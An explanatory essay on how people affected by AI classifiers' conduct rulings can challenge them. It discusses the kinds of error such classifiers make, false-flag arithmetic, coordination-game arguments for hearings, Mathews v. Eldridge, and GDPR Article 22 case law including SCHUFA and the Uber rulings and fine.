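# Appeal, contestation and human review when AI models classify conduct

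## What is a model-issued conduct classification, and how can it be wrong?

A conduct classification is a ruling that a particular action is permitted or forbidden under a stated rule. Referees, tax inspectors and courts make such rulings every day. Online platforms make billions of them, mostly about posts and advertisements, and increasingly use large language models to do so. A person or firm affected by a ruling may want to know the reasons for it, get a second decision, or have a human make that second decision. Some laws grant a right to one or more of these, the best known being Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). How useful these safeguards are depends on how the ruling was made and what kind of mistake it contains.

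The classifier is a model together with its instructions and the text of a rule written in ordinary language. Given a description of what somebody did, it returns a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a released model of this type. A developer supplies a written policy and the content to judge under it, and the model returns a conclusion along with its written reasoning. Developers trained older classifiers on thousands of labelled examples, and those classifiers learned the pattern in the labels without ever receiving the policy. When the rule is supplied as text, a developer can change it by editing a paragraph, but OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

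A model's label for conduct is usually based on a probability. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that content C violates policy P, given one prompt that joins the instruction, the policy and the content. Whoever runs the classifier chooses, knowingly or by default, the cut-off that turns this probability into "permitted" or "forbidden". A higher cut-off produces fewer false flags (permitted conduct labelled forbidden) and more misses (forbidden conduct labelled permitted).

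### From the label to the sanction

A label does no harm until someone acts on it by banning an account, taking down a listing or refusing to deal. OpenAI leaves developers to decide "how, if at all" they use the model's conclusions. *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance scheme for AI agents, also treats the rule, the detection of violations and the sanction as separate parts. The party issuing the label and the parties imposing the penalty can therefore be strangers to each other.

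Suppose a small firm sells lamps through an online marketplace and uses an AI agent to write the listings, set the prices and answer orders. The agent is the rule-taker, meaning the person, firm or AI agent whose conduct the classifier rules on. The firm is its principal, the person or firm on whose behalf an AI agent acts. The marketplace has a rule against deceptive advertising, under which a listing must not mislead buyers about the product, its price or its delivery. One of the agent's listings says "dispatched within 24 hours". The marketplace's classifier receives the rule, the listing and a file of shipping data, and returns "forbidden". The marketplace then publishes the label "deceptive advertiser" for the firm. Buyers' and suppliers' agents check sellers' labels before they trade, and they stop trading with the firm. It loses its customers even though the marketplace has not banned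 it.

Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* (2026) counts more than 24.9 million suspended advertiser accounts and more than 8.3 billion blocked or removed ads, over 421 million of them for misrepresentation, in a year when the company relied heavily on its Gemini models for enforcement. In *We've significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions*, Google says it sometimes suspends legitimate advertisers, either through its own error or because they unintentionally broke a policy. It reports cutting incorrect suspensions by over 80% but doesn't give the number before or after, so outsiders can't tell how many remain.

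The other half, in which trading partners do the punishing, exists mainly as proposals. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests that the law could require anyone dealing with an AI agent to check that its registration is valid, so that revoking the registration would work as an "off-switch". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a more graduated response, in which each counterparty narrows its dealings with an agent in proportion to a verified breach and restores them after a remedy. The lamp firm's trading partners, by contrast, acted on an unverified label and have no rule for when to resume dealing with the firm.

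In the example the marketplace both writes the rule and runs the classifier. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, propose a dedicated body for the job, the Model Specification Institution (MSI). It builds on Hadfield and Weingast's model of law, in which a "classification institution" tells a group which conduct to punish. An MSI would work roughly like this:

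1. Selection rules bring together a citizen assembly, an expert panel, a jury or a similar body. Democratic procedures fix those rules, and AI developers do not pick the members.
2. That body writes and maintains a specification document, which sets out the standards.
3. The MSI turns the document into datasets of example rulings and into reward models (models that score behaviour, for use in training other models).
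4. AI agents can also query the MSI through a software interface while they work, and get a ruling on the case in front of them.
5. The interface can refer hard questions to a human jury, or to a prediction of what such a jury would decide.

The essay gives the example of a retailer's purchasing agent that receives a message from a local politician who wants the retailer to drop a supplier. A retailers' trade association might run an MSI whose document commits members to resisting political pressure when choosing suppliers. That general commitment probably settles the matter if the politician's complaint is that the supplier opposed their re-election. It helps less if the politician alleges unfair labour practices, because the answer then depends on whether those practices have been legally established and how contested the labour rules are. Such questions would be decided by the jury or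 by a prediction of its verdict.

A predicted verdict is the output of another classifier, so relying on one would send the hardest cases from one model to another. Hadfield and colleagues want these predictions regularly grounded in cases that a real jury has heard, but this helps only to the extent that a new case resembles the old ones. Their account of the MSI explains how an agent obtains an answer but not how anyone would dispute it. The essay is a research agenda and reports no trial of an MSI.

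### Four kinds of error

If the lamp firm believes the ruling against its agent is wrong, it could mean at least four things, and fixing one kind of error often won't fix another.

The facts may have been wrong. The shipping file shows lamps leaving four days after each order, but the courier's system logged the scan at the regional depot instead of the collection from the firm's door. The classifier applied a sensible rule correctly to a false record. A second reviewer, even a careful human, would reach the same result from the same file, so the firm needs a way to submit the collection receipts and get a ruling on the corrected file. Such errors are hard to avoid where a classifier works from indirect evidence. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* (2026), its models weigh signals that include account age, behavioural cues and campaign patterns.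 Fraudsters often have new accounts with erratic activity, but so do honest firms in their first month.

The classifier can also misread the rule when the record is accurate. The lamps left within 24 hours and arrived after five days, and the classifier treated "dispatched" as "delivered". The file needs no correction, but the firm needs a new decision by a better reader of the rule. There is a fair amount of evidence that language models make this sort of error. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter the ruling on unchanged content, and *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that giving a general-purpose model a written policy is not stable enough on its own.

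Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* and had several models rule on the same posts under Bluesky's policy, which they split into 177 rules. Two of the models, gemma4 and qwen3.5, usually agreed with each other on the posts that Bluesky had already flagged, and when they agreed they cited much the same rules (a rank correlation of 0.82 between their citation counts). The correlation fell to 0.58 on posts where they disagreed. Typically, gemma4 labelled such a post "rude" and cited the definition of rudeness, while qwen3.5 labelled it safe and cited the exceptions. A model's citations may not show what produced its label, but the pattern suggests that the two models interpreted the same policy differently. Adding detailed enforcement rules to the bare list of labels helped, roughly halving the share of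 posts that the models flagged.

Third, the facts and the reading may both be right but the rule bad. For example, the marketplace might count any dispatch promise as deceptive if the seller has broken it once in the past year, and the lamp firm broke it once, during a flood. The label is correct under the rule, so an appeal to a reviewer who has to apply the same rule will rightly fail. The firm needs access to whoever can amend the rule or grant an exception, which in an MSI would be the body that keeps the specification document. When a rule is vague, this case is harder to distinguish from the previous one. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small model for labelling content, says that under an ambiguous policy a model can succeed by relying on general cultural notions of what "seems" problematic, without following the written text. If the marketplace never defined "mislead", the firm cannot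 easily show that the classifier misread it.

Finally, the label may be attached to the wrong party. For example, another agent may have copied the lamp firm's storefront and posted the listing under the firm's name, or the listing may date from before the firm bought the shop. In both cases the conduct was deceptive and the rule is fine, so the remedy is to establish who acted, move the label and tell everyone who relied on it. This requires a way to link an agent to whoever is behind it, and Hadfield argues that the basic infrastructure for this is missing. She proposes registering agents publicly, as companies are registered, so that the businesses and regulators that interact with an autonomous agent can identify its user.

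The firm may not find out which of the four it faces, especially if it sees only that others have stopped responding. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer AI agent among agents that shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as using a made-up word in place of "because". Rule-breakers got the reply "No response." A newcomer that could review its previous rounds but had no component for inferring rules mostly failed to work out the rule, even when it ran on a frontier model. The rules were deliberately arbitrary, which makes them harder to guess than a ban on deceptive advertising, but the refusals still gave the newcomer very little information.

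### How many flags are wrong

Because forbidden conduct is usually rare, most flags can be false even when the classifier is good. Suppose agents on the marketplace take 100,000 actions a day and 1% of those actions are forbidden. The classifier catches 95% of the forbidden actions and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted ones. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
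| Forbidden | 950 | 50 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 1,980 (false flags) | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,930 | 97,070 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,930 flags, 1,980 are false, or about 68%. The classifier is nonetheless right about 98% of all actions. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are forbidden, *t* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of permitted actions that it wrongly flags, then

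share of flags that are false = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pt*].

Catching more violations barely changes the share of flags that are false. With *t* at 100%, it would be 66%. The false-flag rate *f* has a much larger effect, and most flags would be right if it fell below about 0.96%. The base rate *p* matters as much as *f*. If 10% of actions were forbidden, the same classifier would produce 9,500 correct flags and 1,800 false ones, so only 16% of its flags would be wrong.

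Majumdar and colleagues found something close to this with real posts. Human annotators judged that 2.7% of a random sample of 1,000 posts broke the policy. Four models given the full written policy had a precision (the share of flags that are right) between 0.31 and 0.55, so 69% of the least precise model's flags were false. The same models, with the same policy, reached a precision of 0.87 or 0.88 on a sample of posts that Bluesky had already flagged, 83.7% of which the annotators judged to be violations. The random-sample figures imply that the models wrongly flagged between 1.5% and 3.5% of permitted posts, so the 2% in the example is realistic. The 95% catch rate is generous, because these models caught only 58% to 67% of the violations.

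The random sample contained only about 27 violating posts, so its precision figures are rough. Violations in the flagged posts also probably differed from those in the random sample in how blatant they were, not only in how common they were. The study suggests that some permitted actions are more likely to be falsely flagged than others. The models flagged none of 1,000 posts from verified organisations. False flags seem to be concentrated on conduct that comes close to breaking the rules, which would put a firm with breezy advertising copy at much more risk than one with dull copy.

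Large platforms report much better precision than 32%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. To match the Facebook figure, the marketplace's classifier could make only about 94 false flags a day, fewer than one for every thousand permitted actions. Error rates also depend on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted, while the 91% means that roughly one enforcement action in eleven was a mistake. The number of mistakes can also change suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for a short time in late 2025.

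Meta computes these figures itself. Its *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers take a sample of the content on which the company has acted and label it again as violating or not "according to our policies". Reviewers can catch a misread rule this way, but not a bad rule, because a removal that faithfully follows a bad policy counts as correct. They will also often miss a false record if they have no better evidence than the classifier had.

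## Why should such a classification be open to challenge?

Relabelling a sample of rulings, as Meta does, lets a platform estimate how many are wrong, but it doesn't help the lamp firm, which wants its own label removed. People defend a right to challenge rulings because it keeps everyone willing to enforce the rules, because it corrects mistakes, or because it treats people with respect. These reasons lead to different views about who should be able to challenge a ruling and what the procedure should be.

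### Keeping the boycott together

The lamp firm lost its customers because many buyers separately stopped dealing with it. Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, set out a game that explains when such a boycott deters cheating. One seller trades repeatedly with two buyers, and no court or police force can punish the seller. Each round goes roughly like this:

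1. Each buyer decides whether to buy, and pays in advance.
2. The seller sometimes gets a chance to cut costs at one buyer's expense, for instance by using a slower courier, and decides whether to take it.
3. Both buyers see what the seller did. A buyer who considers it wrongful says so.
4. A classification institution announces whether the conduct was wrongful under a common set of rules. It has no power to punish.
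5. If the conduct was wrongful, each buyer decides separately whether to boycott the seller in the next round.

Suppose the price *P* is 100 and honest delivery costs the seller *c* = 48, which it saves by cheating. Each buyer who boycotts costs the seller 52 in lost profit next round. If money next round is worth 90% of money now (a discount factor δ of 0.9), that loss is worth 46.8 today. One buyer's boycott costs the seller less than the 48 it saved by cheating, but a boycott by both costs it 93.6. The game covers cases like this, where δ(*P* − *c*) < *c* < 2δ(*P* − *c*) and neither buyer can deter the seller alone.

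The buyers disagree about what counts as cheating, though, and neither can see the other's reasons. A buyer that keeps almost no stock may see a two-day delay as a serious breach, while a buyer with a full warehouse hardly notices it. If each buyer boycotted over private grievances, the other wouldn't know when to join in and the seller wouldn't know what to avoid. The institution's rulings give all three the same answer about what counts as cheating.

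A buyer will not enforce just any set of rules, because boycotting means going without a purchase that was still worth making. Let the goods be worth *V* = 150 to the buyer, and suppose an unchecked seller cheats this buyer with probability θ = 20% in each round, which makes the goods worthless. The buyer's average profit is then 20 a round, and a boycott costs it that 20 once. In return, deterrence is worth up to 30 in every later round. How much of the 30 the buyer gets depends on *r*, the share of the conduct it privately considers wrongful that the common rules also forbid. If a boycott is sure to establish deterrence, it pays when

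*r* ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ] × [(1 − θ)*V* − *P*]/(θ*V*).

With these numbers, *r* needs to be only about 7%. If money next round were worth half as much as money now, *r* would have to be 67%. So only a patient buyer will put up with rules that ignore most of its grievances. *r* must also be higher if the buyer doubts that the other will join in.

A buyer boycotts a seller who has already cheated, even though the loss is in the past, to maintain its own reputation. If it keeps buying, the other buyer and the seller will infer that it no longer thinks the rules are worth enforcing, and the deterrence that protects it will collapse. Hadfield and Weingast prove that a stable arrangement of this kind can exist, but they don't show how one would arise.

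Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, base their case for a hearing on the buyers' private reasons. The institution doesn't know these reasons, so it can't decide every case in advance, and its rules have to leave room for circumstances nobody has yet imagined. A buyer deciding whether the rules are worth enforcing must therefore guess how the institution would rule on a situation that perhaps only this buyer foresees. Hadfield and Weingast argue that the buyer needs to be confident that it could then present its evidence and reasons, and that the institution has to reason in public so that the other buyer can update its own predictions. This is a conjecture about which institutions would be stable. The game itself contains no hearing, and the institution classifies conduct at no cost to anyone. Hadfield and Weingast also give the hearing first to the buyer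 with the grievance, and add only that, more generally, the seller should have one too.

In this game the lamp firm is the seller, and its complaint is about a false flag. Hadfield and Weingast set false flags aside by assuming that conduct can't trigger a boycott unless the affected buyer objects to it. They also set aside the buyer who extracts money from an honest seller by threatening to complain. If false flags are added to the example, so that the institution condemns a cheating seller with probability *t* and an honest one with probability *f*, cheating raises the risk of a boycott by only *t* − *f*. The boycott then deters the seller if 93.6 × (*t* − *f*) is more than 48, so *t* − *f* must exceed about 51 percentage points.

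Among the models that Majumdar and colleagues tested, the lowest catch rate was 58% and the highest false-flag rate was 3.5%. An institution with both rates would still narrowly deter the seller in the example. Eliminating its false flags would widen the margin by 3.5 percentage points, whereas catching every violation would widen it by 42. So if deterrence is all that matters, the marketplace gains far more from hearing appeals from buyers whose complaints it wrongly rejected than from sellers it wrongly condemned.

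If deterrence works so well that no seller cheats, every remaining boycott hurts an honest firm but barely affects the buyers. At a false-flag rate of 2%, a buyer making a profit of 50 a round loses 1 a round on average to mistaken boycotts, compared with the 30 it can gain from deterrence. Buyers would have a stronger reason to want appeals for sellers if they also sold on the same marketplace and might be flagged next. Otherwise the coordination argument gives little reason to let the lamp firm appeal, since it rests only on the interests of parties whose participation the boycott needs.

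### What the affected party knows

The argument from accuracy helps the firm more directly. The firm has the courier's collection receipts, which the classifier was never given. The party that acted generally knows facts about the act that are missing from the file, and asking that party is often the easiest way to learn them. But asking takes time and money, and a deceptive advertiser will also claim to have receipts.

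American courts weigh these considerations with a test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire and obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then wrote to him that it had tentatively found his disability had ended, gave its reasons, and invited further evidence. Eldridge disputed one statement about his condition and replied that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency confirmed its finding and the benefits stopped. He sued, claiming a constitutional right to an evidentiary hearing before the payments ended. The Court ruled against him six to two (the opinion is on FindLaw, a legal information site).

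*Mathews v. Eldridge Test*, an encyclopedia entry, lists three considerations that courts balance: the importance of the interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away together with the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. On the first, the Court reasoned that Eldridge would get full back pay if he eventually won, and that disabled workers generally need their benefits less desperately than people on welfare, for whom it had required a prior hearing in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). It conceded that review was slow and that someone whose benefits were wrongly stopped might suffer real hardship. On the second, it noted that disability decisions rest mostly on medical reports, which doctors can submit in writing, so a live hearing would add less than in welfare cases, where many recipients could not write effectively or afford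 help. On the third, it accepted that a hearing in every case would add expense and delay.

Eldridge lost, but he received far more process than the lamp firm gets. Before stopping any payment, the agency told him its tentative view and the reasons for it, summarised the evidence, offered him access to the file and asked for a reply. Afterwards he could have sought a fresh decision by the state agency, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then review in court. The marketplace publishes its label without telling the firm beforehand, and the firm finds out when orders stop coming in.

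The test binds government, so the firm could not use it against a private marketplace in court. As a guide to what procedure the firm ought to have, it favours a chance to reply before publication. The strongest reason is that the firm would receive no equivalent of back pay. If the marketplace withdraws the label after two months, the firm does not get back the orders that went elsewhere. Because the dispute is about documents, the firm could make its case in writing, and an oral hearing would add little.

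A reply could help correct any of the four kinds of error except a bad rule. Whether the chance to reply is worth its cost depends on how many flags are wrong. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a wrongly labelled firm loses 1,000, that a short check before publication clears half of the wrongly flagged firms, and that each firm that did deceive buyers does a further 200 of harm during the check. In the previous section's worked example, 68% of flags were false. The average check would then prevent 338 in wrongful losses and allow 65 of extra harm, so it would be worth having if it cost less than about 273. At the 91% precision that Meta reports for Facebook, the check would prevent 45 in wrongful losses and allow 182 of extra harm, so it wouldn't be worth having even if it were free. A marketplace with a classifier that good should publish its labels at once and review them quickly on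 request, ideally compensating firms for wrongful losses.

These sums assume that the check can distinguish genuine receipts from forged ones. A reviewer who accepted every firm's receipts would clear the false flags but miss the forgeries, which is one reason appeal systems try to screen out weak claims.

### Respect and perceived fairness

Both arguments so far depend on the classifier making mistakes, but the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a reason for hearings that would apply even if it made none. As Hadfield and Weingast summarise his view, the rule of law requires a hearing before an impartial tribunal, a right to present evidence and legal argument, and a reasoned explanation of the decision, because respect for human dignity means treating each person as an "active intelligence". *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes a passage in which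 he writes that law treats people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own to present" on how a norm applies to them.

On this view, the lamp firm's owner should be able to argue that "dispatched within 24 hours" was honest, even if the argument is bound to fail. Waldron's argument would condemn a marketplace that opened a chat window in which a model thanked the firm for its comments and changed nothing. But research on procedural justice, which Chen and colleagues review, suggests that people don't always notice the pretence. Some studies found that people rated a process as fairer when they could speak, even if their views had little influence on the outcome. Others found that this benefit disappears when people come to see their participation as a sham. An affected party's sense of being treated fairly is therefore weak evidence that a procedure corrects errors.

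People obey the law partly because they see it as fair, so their reactions to a hearing before a machine still matter. In September 2020, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,710 participants, recruited to match the US population on age, gender, race and politics. Each read one story in which John Smith sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost every time. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. In the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider.

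Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and the differences in the average rating were modest:

| Change in the story | Effect on fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.30 |
| Decision that people could follow instead of one they couldn't | +0.31 |

All three effects were statistically significant, with standard errors of about 0.1 each, and the researchers found no clear sign that the effects varied between the refund, bail and sentencing stories. Hearings raised the ratings of machine judges as well as human ones. If the effects add up, an algorithm that grants a hearing still scores about 0.17 below a human who doesn't. An algorithm that grants a hearing and also makes its decision easy to follow scores about 0.14 above a human who does neither. When both offer the same procedure, the human scores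 roughly half a point higher.

An analysis in the article suggests that this advantage came mostly from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness, and less from doubts about whether John could voice his arguments or whether the judge understood him. If that is right, good evidence of a classifier's accuracy might improve its public standing as much as a human reviewer would. But the analysis was exploratory, and the participants were judging a stranger's case from a short story. Somebody who has just lost their customers may care more about being able to respond. The responses also predate ChatGPT by two years, and opinions about machine judges may have shifted in either direction since.

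The gain of 0.31 also may not carry over to language-model classifiers that give written reasons. In the experiment, a decision counted as interpretable if it followed a flowchart that John or anyone else could trace and replicate. A language model can write a fluent explanation of its ruling without providing steps that anyone could check in this way.

### The case for a final answer

The coordination game also provides the best argument against repeated challenges. Hadfield and Weingast's model requires that everyone classifies the same conduct the same way and knows that everyone else does. They therefore call for an "authoritative steward", a single arbiter who resolves ambiguities, which they think explains why established legal systems usually have one supreme court.

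Ambiguity spoils the signal that a boycott sends. When a ruling is clear, everyone can infer that a buyer who keeps trading with a cheat has given up on the rules, but when it is in doubt, the buyer may just have read it differently. Hadfield and Weingast expect "potentially sharp" limits to how much ambiguity the arrangement can withstand, though they have not proved it. In the 2014 article they add that the room for uncertainty is much smaller than a single buyer's tolerance for risk would suggest, since each buyer must also be confident about what the others will predict.

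A pending appeal creates this sort of doubt. If the lamp firm disputes its label, some buyers' agents will keep up the boycott and others will wait for the result, and an agent that waits looks the same as one that has stopped enforcing the rules. The problem doesn't arise in the game, which assumes that a definitive ruling is available before anyone has to act on it. In practice, either the hearing must come before the label, or the marketplace must say what trading partners should do with a label under appeal. The game's requirements allow the firm one hearing followed by a final ruling, but they don't allow it to try one reviewer after another until somebody agrees, especially if the reviewers are models that read the same policy in different ways, as Majumdar and colleagues' two models did.

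Delay weakens deterrence too. In the example, cheating brought the seller 48 and a boycott in the next round cost it 93.6. If an appeal suspends the boycott, each round of waiting takes a tenth off the present value of that penalty. After seven rounds it falls below 48, so a seller who expects to drag out the appeal that long will cheat. For the impatient seller, who values money next round half as much as money now, one round of delay is enough. The delay needed would be shorter if the calculation included further cheating during the appeal. Leaving the label in place during the appeal removes the incentive to stall, but honest firms lose more. Mathews involved the same choice between a hearing before the harm and one after it.

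Reviewers also cost money. If advertisers appealed over one in a thousand of the 8.3 billion ads that Google blocked or removed in 2025, and each appeal took a person ten minutes, Google would need about 700 full-time reviewers. Google could afford them, but a small marketplace with a proportionate caseload might choose to label fewer firms instead, which would leave its buyers less protected.

An advance ruling could prevent some disputes. In the coordination game, the seller can find out how the institution would classify an action before taking it, and agents could do the same by querying Hadfield's proposed Model Specification Institution. The lamp firm's agent could have asked whether "dispatched within 24 hours" was acceptable wording, and a clear answer would have prevented a later dispute over its meaning. Hadfield and Weingast thought that a system relying on such queries would be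 expensive, would soon overwhelm a single arbiter and would force traders to reveal private information. Language models have made the first two objections less serious. But an advance ruling could not have protected the firm from a depot scan that misdated its parcels.

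## What does Article 22 of the GDPR require when a machine decides?

Unlike the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which binds only government, Article 22 of the GDPR also binds private companies. The GDPR has applied across the European Union since May 2018 and regulates what organisations do with personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable human being. That human being is called the data subject, and whoever decides why and how to use the data is called the controller. Article 22 gives data subjects a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Three exceptions allow such decisions, but controllers who rely on them must provide the data subject with certain safeguards.

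Suppose for now that the lamp firm is one woman trading under her own name, so that the label "deceptive advertiser" is information about her and the marketplace is the controller. Although Article 22 is worded as a "right not to be subject" to certain decisions, it prohibits them in principle, whether or not she objects. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what EU law means, held this in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency. The marketplace therefore needs an exception before it starts labelling sellers, even if nobody complains.

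### Whether a human really decided

A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely approve a machine's output without any actual influence on the result, according to 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view on 4 April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that its software only flagged possible fraud, which employees on a risk team then investigated. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't proved it. The employees who supposedly made the decisions never gave the drivers a hearing, and Uber provided no information about those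 employees' qualifications or knowledge, so the court concluded that their involvement was little more than symbolic. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to tell drivers more about its automated decisions, including the "fraud probability score" it kept on each of them.

Uber lost this point because it couldn't document what its staff did, and the lamp firm's marketplace would face the same problem. In the worked example, its classifier flags 2,930 actions a day. One employee could spend just under ten seconds on each flag in an eight-hour day, which is too little time to open a shipping file. Giving each flag ten minutes would take about 61 employees. A reviewer who usually agrees with the classifier isn't necessarily rubber-stamping, since the classifier may usually be right. But 68% of these flags are false, so reviewers who approved nearly all of them could hardly be looking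 at the evidence.

The decision must also have legal or "similarly significant" effects. Cancelling a contract or refusing a state benefit has legal effects. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A label that makes a sole trader lose her customers should easily qualify. Short interruptions are harder to classify. In the 2021 ruling, the lower court found that one driver's brief automatic suspension fell outside Article 22 because it had no lasting effect.

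### Labels that others enforce

The marketplace could also argue that it only publishes a label and that buyers decide how to act on it. SCHUFA made much the same argument. The agency calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and supplies this score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person whom the judgment calls OQ, who then asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, OQ sued, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice.

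The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court was worried that counting only the refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because OQ would have to ask the bank for an explanation it didn't have, and the agency that had the explanation would have no duty to provide it.

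The buyers' agents in the lamp example look up the label and stop trading, so they draw on it about as strongly as anyone could, and the label would probably count as a decision by the marketplace. However, one buyer's refusal to order a lamp isn't serious by itself, as a bank's refusal of a loan is. The owner suffers because hundreds of buyers act alike. The Court treated the score as the decision, which suggests that everyone's reliance on it should count together, but the Court hasn't had to decide a case like this.

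Under *SCHUFA*, the marketplace's duties also depend on how buyers use the label. If most buyers' agents treated it as one of twenty signals, publishing it might not be a decision under Article 22. Telling buyers not to rely on the label alone probably wouldn't help the marketplace if they did so anyway, because the Court looked at how banks used the scores in practice.

### What the exceptions allow

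A controller may make a solely automated decision if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the data subject has explicitly consented. A decision based on especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, also requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

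The marketplace would most likely rely on its contract with the seller. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation isn't necessary if an effective, less intrusive way to do the job exists. People would only have to check the flags, not read all 100,000 actions a day, which the marketplace could fairly say no human team can do. Its argument would therefore be about whether it can afford the 61 reviewers. Consent is a weak basis here, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and a seller who must accept the terms to trade has little choice.

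SCHUFA was in a worse position because it had no contract with the people it scored, so it needed a law to authorise the scoring. The Court seriously doubted that the German provision on credit scores was compatible with the GDPR, but left the question to the court in Wiesbaden.

### What the data subject can demand

A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the data subject obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. In *SCHUFA* the Court held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide the same minimum. A data subject could use these rights to get a false record or a misreading of a rule corrected, but they do little about a bad rule, because Article 22 does not oblige the reviewer to change it.

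The article also leaves out most of what would make an appeal effective. It doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the team that runs the classifier, or the controller to suspend the decision during the review. Under the GDPR's general rules, requests are free and the controller has a month to respond, or up to three months in complex cases. A small firm that loses its customers for that long could go out of business.

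Other articles of the GDPR fill some of these gaps when the dispute is about facts. Under Article 16 the owner can have inaccurate data about her corrected, and under Article 19 the marketplace must then tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Article 18 comes close to suspending the label, because the marketplace must restrict its use of the data while it checks any accuracy she contests. But Article 18 also allows continued use to protect the rights of others, so the marketplace could argue that it needs to keep the label up to protect buyers.

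People struggle to contest a decision when they don't know how the machine reached it. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer invoked Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian authorities ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information, and the parties then disputed whether it had provided enough.

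The Court held that the controller must explain, concisely and in a way that is easy to understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the outcome. If the controller believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

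For the lamp firm, a good answer would be that the classifier would have returned "permitted" if the record had shown the parcels leaving within 24 hours. The owner would then know to check the depot scans, which she could not learn from the classifier's weights. The answer also has to concern the data that mattered to her case, so a general statement that the marketplace uses AI to detect misleading advertisements would not be enough. Whether a language model can give a true answer of this kind about its own ruling is a separate problem.

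### The Uber fine of August 2026

Court cases like these depend on individuals who are willing to sue, but a regulator can look at the whole system and impose a fine. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR so far, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 for transferring data to the United States.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, traces the case to a 2020 complaint. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, brought it for more than 170 French drivers and extended it in 2021. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. It had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024 over data transfers outside the EU.

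Uber's software deactivated drivers on two grounds, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. One was suspected fraud, for example when the system concluded that a driver had taken a detour to inflate a fare or had accepted a trip without meaning to complete it. Uber temporarily blocked some of these drivers' accounts. The other was a low average customer rating, for which the Dutch regulator said the computer sometimes closed accounts permanently.

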